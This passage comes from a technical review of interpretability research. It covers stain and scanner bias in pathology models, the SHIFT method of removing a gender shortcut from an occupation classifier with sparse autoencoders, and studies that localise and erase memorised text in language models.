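| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Filiot and colleagues also clustered Phikon-v2's representations of the Camelyon patches and scored how well the clusters matched a set of labels, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Before retraining, the score was 0.46 for the medical centre and 0.00 for the presence of a tumour. After retraining, it was 0.01 for the centre and 0.67 for the tumour. None of these centres had supplied images for the retraining.

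The researchers also examined the layers of H-optimus-0. At the output, changing the scanner seemed to shift all the representations in roughly the same direction, which suggests that subtracting the shift might be enough. But after retraining, the model could match images of the same tissue from different scanners about eight layers earlier than before. The researchers take this as a sign that corrections at the output do not go deep enough, but it shows only that retraining changed the earlier layers. Comparing retraining directly with an output correction would be a better test.

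The July paper does not describe its training data or objective, so other researchers cannot reproduce the method. SPECTRA's developers published theirs. They used a public set of slides in which 13 staining procedures and seven scanners produced 91 images of the same collection of tissues, with matching positions aligned. The model sees a patch under one combination of stain and scanner and has to pick out the same position among 900 patches under another combination. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so recognising those does not help. Leaving out some weights for similar tissue, the loss for patch *i* is

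loss = −log [ exp(*sᵢᵢ*/0.07) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sᵢⱼ*/0.07) ]

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between patch *i* and candidate *j*, and *sᵢᵢ* is its similarity to the correct match. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.90 and a single wrong candidate has 0.83, the fraction inside the logarithm is 73%. With 899 wrong candidates at 0.83, it falls to 0.3%, so the model needs a much larger gap in similarity between the correct match and the wrong candidates.

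Both groups also tested the retrained models on other tasks. Filiot and colleagues report that average performance on slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100 and conclude that there was no trade-off. However, one model got slightly worse at predicting gene activity and another at classifying patches. SPECTRA improved all seven models' average results on predicting gene activity and on 38 slide-level classification tasks. Its gains on the robustness index are somewhat overstated, because the developers used that index to decide which version of each model to keep.

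SPECTRA also had drawbacks. Four of the seven models became less well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely, and for three of them the change was larger than the variation between training runs. On a task based on TCGA images, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points.

The retrained models may score lower on TCGA because they no longer use the hospital to guess the cancer type. But the retraining could also have removed useful information about the tissue, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* states that its experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations. The improvements on other collections make a general loss of biological information less likely. A more direct test would compare the original and retrained models on the same cancer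 types in slides from institutions outside TCGA.

### What hospital labels leave out

The robustness index and the margin both require a label for the suspected shortcut, so they cannot reveal one that nobody recorded. Zech and colleagues found such a case within Mount Sinai, where a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. They discovered only afterwards, by looking at the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its scans with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department was a useful clue to the diagnosis. In an index based on hospitals, all these scans would have had the same label.

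Tissue slides can differ within a hospital too. Ebbert and Della Corte took patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same Dutch hospital. Classifiers using the representations of seven models identified which biopsy a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% by chance. Classifiers that graded the tissue scored 20 to 27 percentage points higher on new patches from biopsies used in training than on patches from other biopsies.

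Some of that gap may come from preparing each slide separately, and some may reflect real differences between the patients' tumours. HistoEncoder, the model that identified biopsies most accurately, was also the best at grading tissue from unfamiliar biopsies. Removing everything that distinguishes one biopsy from another could therefore make a model worse.

The same difficulty applies to whole hospitals, which differ in their patients as well as their equipment. The average patient in the pneumonia study was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, so even identical scanners would have produced collections that looked different. de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove a centre's influence from a finished model without bias, because properties such as cancer risk probably differ between centres along with the stain. SPECTRA's aligned slides largely avoid this problem for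 stains and scanners, since the tissue is the same or comes from a neighbouring slice, but they cannot separate a hospital's equipment from its patients in ordinary data. After correction for stain and scanner, a hospital with older patients may still form its own cluster, and this would count against the model on a robustness index even if age matters to the diagnosis.

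## The occupation classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) recreated the problem of the early COVID-19 detectors in a text classifier. Occupation and gender were perfectly correlated in their training data, as diagnosis and the source of the scan had been for the detectors. To solve the problem, they had a person read the features the classifier used and decide which ones were relevant to the task.

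### A collection of biographies

The text came from a dataset introduced in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 biographies, collected from web pages, of people in 28 occupations. Pronouns indicate each person's gender. A classifier has to predict the person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, because that sentence names the occupation.

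For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the share of women and the share of men whom a classifier identified correctly. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the more the difference favoured women, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 for three kinds of classifier. Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. If 20% of surgeons are women, and a recruiter's software recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones, women make up 16% of the surgeons it finds.

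Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" made the gaps smaller and hardly affected overall accuracy. But the correlation between the gaps and the share of women was still 0.71 to 0.74, because other words also carry information about gender.

### Labels that fit two rules

Marks and colleagues used only biographies of professors and nurses. Their training set, which they call the ambiguous set, contained male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1. The rules "answer 1 for nurses" and "answer 1 for women" agree on every one of these biographies, so they have the same loss. As with the cows in fields, more data of the same kind would not show which rule the person who set the task meant.

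The test set was balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only occupation would match 100% of the occupation labels and 50% of the gender labels, and one that used only gender would do the reverse.

The classifier built on the smaller of their two language models matched occupation 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. Let *a* be its accuracy at occupation on male professors and female nurses, and *b* its accuracy on the other two groups, where a wrong occupation means a match with gender:

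(*a* + *b*) / 2 = 61.9%

(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 87.4%

This gives *a* = 99.3% and *b* = 24.5%. The classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people in its training set, but wrong about three times out of four when a person's gender suggested a different occupation from their actual one.

### Splitting activations into features

Marks and colleagues used the language models Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. The first version of their paper, in 2024, reported only the Pythia results. They left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, averaged over the tokens of each biography.

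To see what the classifier relied on, they used sparse autoencoders at many points in each model. For an activation vector *x*, the Pythia autoencoders compute

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*𝒹 *f* + *b*

The list *f* says how active each feature is, and it is 64 times as long as *x*. Each column of *W*𝒹 is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the active features. *W*ₑ, *b* and *c* are also learned. Training minimises

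loss = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖₂ + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by λ, which was 0.1 for Pythia.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If vectors in this direction are common, training favours giving them their own feature. Every column of *W*𝒹 must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations, without making the features any sparser.

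This loss does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. The reconstruction is also imperfect. The Pythia autoencoders missed between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on where in the model they were. Marks and colleagues add the missing part back, so that removing a feature changes nothing else. But nobody can interpret that part, so inspecting the features would not reveal a bias located there.

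### From features to a corrected classifier

Their method, SHIFT (short for "spurious human-interpretable feature trimming"), begins by ranking the features. If *m* is the classifier's loss on a training biography, the effect of feature *i* is the change in *m* when its activation *fᵢ* is set to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimate it from the gradient:

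effect ≈ −*fᵢ* × ∂*m*/∂*fᵢ*

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, its estimated effect is that removing it would raise the loss by 0.6. Where this estimate is poor, averaging the gradient at ten points between the feature's activation and zero improves it. Pythia had 67 features with effects large enough to be worth inspecting, and Gemma had 46.

The researchers then examined each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to the task. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In all, they marked 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features as irrelevant, and set them to zero.

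The last step is optional. It retrains the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies, with the irrelevant features still switched off.

SHIFT depends on features that people can understand. Human raters gave the features most important to this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to understand. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could not tell which ones to remove.

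### Accuracy before and after

They compared SHIFT with several alternatives. A *concept bottleneck* describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Two other methods remove the neurons or features that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. SHIFT never uses that set. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in per cent. For gender, 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the accuracy at predicting occupation for the group on which the classifier did worst.

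| Method | Pythia: occupation | Gender | Worst | Gemma: occupation | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
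| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to matching the classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors. In Gemma, removing the features also made the classifier worse at recognising occupations. Retraining repaired this without bringing the bias back, presumably because the classifier could use occupation more easily than gender in the remaining activations.

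This is strong evidence that the classifier used the removed features and that a person can pick them out, but weaker evidence that fixing the classifier requires a sparse autoencoder. The concept bottleneck has no autoencoder and came within about six points of SHIFT for Gemma's worst group. Both methods rely on a person who knows what the task is about, and much of the improvement probably comes from that. The researchers did not compare SHIFT with the simple remedy of deleting names and pronouns and retraining. They also chose the Gemma layer on which the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

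### Removing a bias that someone has named

Later researchers turned the experiment into an automatic benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the score as

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores 26.6/31.1 = 0.86 for Pythia and 8.3/27.3 = 0.30 for Gemma. In the benchmark, however, a probe trained to predict gender selects the features, so the bias is already known and labelled. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) added a language model to judge the features in place of a human. Scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so once a probe has selected the gender features, judging them changes the ranking of autoencoders fairly little.

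*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied this test and seven others to more than 200 autoencoders. For most designs, larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations better but were worse at removing the bias, and this held when the researchers removed more features.

They suspect that a larger dictionary can split one concept into many narrow features, so a person has to find more of them. They also suspect that the sparsity penalty encourages *feature absorption*. The word "actress" could activate both an "actress" feature and a "female" feature, but the penalty is smaller if only one activates. The autoencoder may therefore learn an "actress" feature that includes the female direction, and a "female" feature that does not activate on that word. Removing only the "female" feature then leaves some of the gender information behind.

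Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B but not on a small Pythia model. Researchers still use the test to evaluate new training methods, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports consistent gains over a standard autoencoder on Pythia.

The choice of training text may also matter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised autoencoders for rare concepts and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% before retraining, compared with 76.0% for a general autoencoder. But it used the balanced set to choose the features, so the result does not test whether SHIFT can do without such data, which is meant to be its main advantage.

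### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoders isolate the concepts that a model uses, classifiers built on their features should work well even when data is scarce or messy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary probes, then chose again with autoencoder probes added to the candidates.

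With plenty of data, validation chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. With few examples or very unequal classes, adding autoencoder probes to the candidates gave no meaningful improvement. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

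One part of the study resembles SHIFT. The researchers had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task, and kept only the best. On two tasks this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant features were not the main problem. Relevant features could fail too. One for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

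Other comparisons with simple methods also went against sparse autoencoders:

- *Detecting harmful requests.* Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that linear probes did better on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.
- *Erasing knowledge.* Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Farrell and colleagues (2024) in which autoencoder features were less effective than standard methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons.
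- *Steering*, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replied that autoencoders can win, with experiments on a version of Gemma-2-9B, so this question is still open.

These results are consistent with the repair of the occupation classifier, because an ordinary probe for gender needs examples that break the correlation between gender and occupation, or at least separate gender labels. But they do mean that anyone who has such labels should try the simpler method first.

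### Finding a bias that nobody expected

SHIFT needs no gender labels, and Marks and colleagues state that it works even when its user does not know in advance what the unintended signals are. But the people who judged the features had built the dataset around gender, so the experiment did not test whether someone unaware of the bias would have noticed it. Such a person probably would have, because many of the features responded to gendered pronouns or names. A subtler bias would be harder to recognise, as the blinded study of dog-breed classifiers showed for other kinds of explanation.

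Flaws in published datasets are a better test, because nobody planted them. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of texts labelled as human or ChatGPT. One autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could score well without learning anything about style.

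On CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, another feature responded to sentences that looked ungrammatical but had the label "grammatical". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the 25% figure may be too high. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the models' majority considerably more often than logistic regression did.

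The researchers found both flaws with sparse autoencoders, but ordinary logistic regression could also reveal them. When they ran the logistic regression classifier for AI text over 2.8 million tokens of other writing, it too responded most to punctuation. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

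Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept most of the negative results but argue that they concern a different use of sparse autoencoders. Users who probe or steer a model already have a concept in mind, whereas users searching for unknown biases need to find one, and Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are especially good at this. Kantamneni and colleagues concede part of the point, since a single probe gives one coarse direction while an autoencoder can list several separate features, many with descriptions already available online.

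The two dataset flaws support this view only weakly. They show that an autoencoder can help someone notice an unexpected flaw, which the occupation experiment could not show. But the researchers already knew about the punctuation when they looked for it in the logistic regression, so they cannot tell whether they would have noticed it there without that knowledge. A fairer comparison would give one group the autoencoder features and another the ordinary probe, without telling either group what was wrong with the data.

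## Searching for the neurons that hold a memorised passage or picture

Marks and colleagues repaired the occupation classifier by finding the features that carried the bias and switching them off. To remove one private email from a language model, a developer would similarly need to find a small set of neurons or weights that hold that email and little else. This search is called localisation. Such a set may not exist, because memorised examples can share the same parts of a network. In the toy model that stored its examples as corners of a polygon, all the examples shared the same two hidden dimensions. Real networks have far more hidden dimensions, and in image classifiers, changing a handful of neurons has often been enough to undo a memorised answer.

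### Wrongly labelled pictures

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. They first changed 10% of the labels to wrong ones, so they knew which examples the networks had to memorise. Earlier work had concluded that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

To check this, they took a trained network, reset one layer to its random starting values, and retrained only that layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, even though the layer had not been retrained on those pictures. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels. If the wrong labels do not come back, that does not show that the reset layer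 held them, because retraining may have found a different solution.

The researchers then searched for individual neurons in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For a given picture, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal should most increase the loss on that picture while keeping the loss on other pictures low. They set that neuron to zero and repeated the search until the network's answer for the picture changed. Convolutional layers apply copies of the same pattern detector all over a picture, so the researchers removed all copies of a detector at once and counted them as one neuron.

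Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Over 90% of the mislabelled pictures needed fewer than ten. The neurons were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of picture. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled picture also did less damage to the network's other answers.

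Removing five neurons can change a memorised answer even if they hold only part of the memory. Suppose a network has memorised a frog photograph as "cat". Its general knowledge of frogs gives "frog" a score of 6, and 20 neurons that respond to this particular photograph each add 0.4 to "cat", for a total of 8. Removing six of the 20 lowers "cat" to 5.6 and changes the answer, though the other 14 still hold most of the memory. For a correctly labelled frog, general knowledge does not compete with memory, so the label may have a larger lead and take more neurons to overturn. The low count may therefore partly reflect how easily a memorised answer can be overturned.

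### Giving each example its own neurons

Maini and colleagues also tried to choose in advance where a network would memorise. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons in each layer active for every picture. Each training picture is also assigned a small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the researchers switched off all the picture-specific neurons. The table shows how often the network then gave the label it had been trained on, and its accuracy on test pictures.

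| Pictures | Mislabelled: before / after | Correctly labelled: before / after | Test: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% / 3.1% | 99.9% / 90.8% | 79.3% / 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 99.2% | 99.0% / 99.3% |
| House numbers | 99.6% / 1.4% | 99.9% / 95.8% | 89.5% / 89.6% |

The network then reproduced almost none of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on test pictures rose slightly. A comparable network trained with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels. Most of the other pictures that the network no longer fitted were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. This fits Feldman's argument about rare examples.

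This is good evidence that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons. We can infer little from it about networks trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training does nothing to keep memorised examples in separate neurons.

### An attention head drawn to rare words

A memorised passage is harder to reproduce than a memorised wrong label, because the model has to get dozens of tokens right in a row. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied the smallest GPT-Neo model. They collected 442 paragraphs for which the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly after a 50-token prompt, and 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten tokens right.

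They first computed the gradients of the loss on each paragraph, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each weight. For memorised paragraphs, these gradients were smaller overall but more concentrated in the lower layers, those nearest the input. They then looked for weights that would make a memorised paragraph less likely without changing the model's other predictions. The weights that stood out belonged to one of the model's 144 attention heads, in a low layer. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it.

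This head attended mostly to rare words. When the researchers ranked the tokens of each prompt by how common they were, the head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with that rank. Rare words also affected the output. In one newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a kind of signature and use it to look up the rest.

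As a check, they tried to remove the memorised paragraphs by retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text than retraining all the weights did, and changed the model's output on other text less. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work. The chosen weights are therefore a good place to intervene, but this does not prove that the paragraphs are stored there. Activation patching, which they also tried, pointed to other parts of the model.

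### Injecting a passage and deleting one

Localisation methods normally can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows where a real model has stored a passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) addressed this problem with two tests in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. Both tests concern neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and alternate with the attention layers.

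In the injection test, the researchers chose a small random set of neurons and trained only the weights leading out of them until the model had memorised a new sentence, such as a definition of a coronavirus variant that emerged after the model's training. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each method found. In the deletion test, they used passages that the model had memorised during its original training. They removed the neurons that a method identified as responsible for one passage, then measured how many tokens of that passage the model still predicted correctly and how much the removal damaged the model's recall of the other memorised passages.

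The table gives results for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the injection test, the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could select 0.2%. In the deletion test, the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons.

| How the method chooses neurons | Injected neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (Hard Concrete) | 67.3% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
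| Learned mask (Slimming) | 63.5% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Most active on the passage | 34.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.3% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Removing each neuron in turn | 21.1% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| At random | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods did far better than chance. The two that learn a mask, by searching for a whole set of neurons to switch off together, were the best at finding injected neurons and at erasing the target. Chang and colleagues report that the two tests ranked the methods consistently across their models. In this model, though, choosing the most active neurons beat integrated gradients on the injection test but erased less of the target in the deletion test and did nearly three times as much damage to other passages.

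The injection test counts how many of the right neurons a method finds, regardless of what else they do. A neuron that is very active on one passage may also be active on many others, and only the deletion test penalises a method for choosing it. The researchers also put the injected sentence entirely in feed-forward neurons, whereas a passage memorised in ordinary training may depend partly on attention heads, which none of the methods searched.

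When memorised passages share neurons, it is unclear which neurons a method should name for each one. Suppose one mailing address depends on neurons 1 to 4 and another on neurons 3 to 6. A method that names neurons 1 to 4 has found everything the first address depends on, but deleting them damages the second. Deleting only 1 and 2 spares the second address but leaves part of the first. In GPT-2, Chang and colleagues found that removing the neurons identified for one address also damaged other addresses, and that quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. They could not tell whether the methods were imprecise or the model used the same neurons for related passages.

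Testing each neuron separately did surprisingly badly, perhaps because two neurons that carry the same information each look unimportant when tested alone. In another experiment on GPT-2, removing neurons across many layers erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from a single layer. The exception was the lowest layer tested, but removing neurons there also damaged the other memorised passages.

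### Recitation that draws on ordinary prediction

Overlap between related passages could be a sign that a model rebuilds a memorised passage largely with its ordinary ability to predict text, as Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. To test this, they continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost identical data. One copy's data also contained new passages at regular intervals, and the other copy served as a control.

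About a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages could be predicted without memorisation, since the control model predicted them too. For the remaining tokens, the researchers gave both models the opening of a memorised passage and copied activations from the model that had memorised it into the control (activation patching). Copying the last layer's activations made the control produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, so the two models' activations were compatible. But hardly any patch made the control produce four memorised tokens in a row.

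Patching also allowed them to measure how far a component's own weights had to change to store the passage. For a feed-forward layer, they compared how often the control produced the memorised token when they copied the layer's input, when they copied its output, and when they copied neither:

reuse = (*p*(input) − *p*(neither)) / (*p*(output) − *p*(neither))

If the token appears 10% of the time with neither, 40% with the input and 60% with the output, reuse is 30/50, or 60%. This means the control's own layer produced 60% of the effect, using weights that were never trained on the passage. Reuse was above 50% in most layers but fell to about 30% in a few low layers, so these are the most likely places for stored information. This roughly agrees with the gradients that Stoehr and colleagues measured, although Huang and colleagues tested a model with only 160 million parameters.

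In another experiment, they replaced single activations in the prompt with activations from random text. Many memorised tokens came out unchanged whichever activation the researchers replaced. Others depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on its opening bracket. The researchers conclude that no single representation of the prompt encodes the whole passage. Replacing one activation at a time can miss information that several prompt tokens carry together, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a single storage place than it is evidence that later tokens need nothing from the prompt.

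The same team also shuffled the tokens of each new passage. Models usually recited less of the shuffled versions, which would be odd if a model needed only an unusual label to find a passage. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that the most memorised documents contain rare tokens, because memorisation there was measured in bits. A shuffled passage is less predictable and so contains more bits per token, which means a model can store more bits of it and still recite fewer tokens.

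If memory and ordinary prediction are mixed in this way, removing a passage should be difficult. Huang and colleagues tested three removal methods on GPT-Neo, using passages with 50-token continuations. After removal, they tried the original prompt, about 1,000 versions that began or ended at a different point, and versions with one word replaced by a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens the model still reproduced. For each set of altered prompts, only the longest match counts.

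| Removal method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to raise the loss on the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, for a few selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two retraining methods, the share of passages the model could still recite in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the altered ones. Taking the best of 1,000 attempts inevitably raises the share somewhat, but if the model could recite a passage in full, retraining had not removed it. Removing neurons was more robust, though the model then often repeated itself when given an altered prompt.

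### Ordinary text is harder to isolate than odd text

The more a memorised passage resembles other text, the harder it seems to be to separate from the rest of the model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used two localisation methods to choose which neurons to delete, and tried to remove both repeated passages of natural text and canaries, which are artificial sequences that researchers plant in the training data. Removing natural passages damaged the model more than removing canaries did. Integrated gradients worked very well on the canaries but less well on the natural text.

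Tests that use canaries therefore make removal look easier than it will be for a news article or a novel. The paper proposes isolating memorised text during training instead of searching for it afterwards, which is the same general idea as example-tied dropout.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) describes BalancedSubnet, a method that tries to limit the damage while learning which weights to delete. It penalises both recitation of the target passages and any increase in the loss on other text. The method needs a list of the passages to remove.

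### Starting, continuing and guessing

Part of the disagreement over location may arise because reciting a passage involves several processes. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the smallest sets of connected components that could account for recitation in the small GPT-Neo model. They compared text at the points where the model either continued a memorised passage or departed from it. The components that could start a recitation could also keep it going, but others could only keep it going. A researcher who studies only the middle of a passage could therefore miss the components that trigger the recitation.

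Some passages a model completes may not be memorised, as the extraction tests on unseen text showed. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?* (2026), examined passages from the Pile for which Pythia models could reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. They call a passage "guessed" if it follows a counting or repeating template, or if its second half largely repeats wording from the first. An example is a list of file names that differ by one word. They call the other passages "recalled".

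To test whether the model processes guessed and recalled passages differently, the researchers trained a small image classifier on pictures of the model's attention weights, which show how much each token draws on each earlier one. The classifier had to distinguish guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 89.0% for the group on which it did worst. The corresponding score was 64.7% with an earlier scheme that divided memorised passages into frequent ones, templates and the remaining rare ones. The new scheme still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for its smaller number of groups.

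Under the old scheme, the classifier most confused the rare passages, which the model had supposedly memorised after five copies or fewer. Dentan and colleagues conclude that these passages do not involve a separate mechanism and that many of them are guesses. Huang and colleagues had reached a similar view by reading the 6% of a Pythia model's memorised passages that seemed rare. Over half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and others were near-copies of text that occurred more often than an exact search could show.

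In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan and colleagues also mapped which attention weights the classifier relied on. For guessed passages, these were mainly in the lower layers, while for recalled passages they were connections between neighbouring tokens in the last layers. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the head Stoehr and colleagues found may be used mostly for guessing.

Separating guessing from recall is useful, but the maps are weaker evidence about mechanism. A passage counts as guessed when it repeats itself, and repetition produces diagonal lines in the attention weights whether or not the output depends on them. The classifier could be detecting those lines, and the researchers would have to remove that attention to test whether it affects the output.

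### One head behind many passages

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did intervene. They excluded code and passages with repeated parts, which left mostly natural English, and still found that the lower layers were the most involved. This counts against the idea that these layers matter mainly for guessing.

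Their method asks how much a passage's own appearance in training would reduce the loss on it, and divides the answer among the parameters. Three quantities determine the effect of a training update on a passage:

effect on loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment between the two)

The alignment is 1 if the update points in exactly the direction that helps the passage most, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it does the most harm. They computed the alignment at saved checkpoints of Pythia models for 32 memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred five times or fewer, and two control groups of passages that the model had not memorised.

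In a model with 1 billion parameters, the alignment between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Updates from the rest of the training data worked against the frequent passages, especially in the lower layers, but had little average effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues interpret this as meaning that some passages need many copies because other text keeps overwriting them and each copy restores what was lost. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* suggests that memorised passages may sit in weights which other text rarely updates, but this fits the rare passages better than the frequent ones.

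The researchers then ranked the parameters by how much they helped the model memorise the sampled passages, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing at most 0.002% of the parameters stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from completing any of the sampled passages exactly, while the loss on the control passages rose by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to prevent exact completion.

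This short list does not show a developer where a particular passage is stored. If disabling one head stops the model from reciting dozens of unrelated passages, that head is very unlikely to store them all. It probably does something the model needs to recite any of them, such as the lookup by rare words that Stoehr and colleagues suggested. Disabling it would make the model worse at reciting in general, not just at reciting one private email.

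The measure of success is also easy to satisfy, because a passage counts as removed if the model gets even one of 32 tokens wrong. Eichin and colleagues found that the original models already made at least one such error on 10% to 20% of the passages in a published list of memorised text, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. They also did not establish how removal affects other predictions. Testing with the altered prompts that Huang and colleagues used would be a sensible next check.

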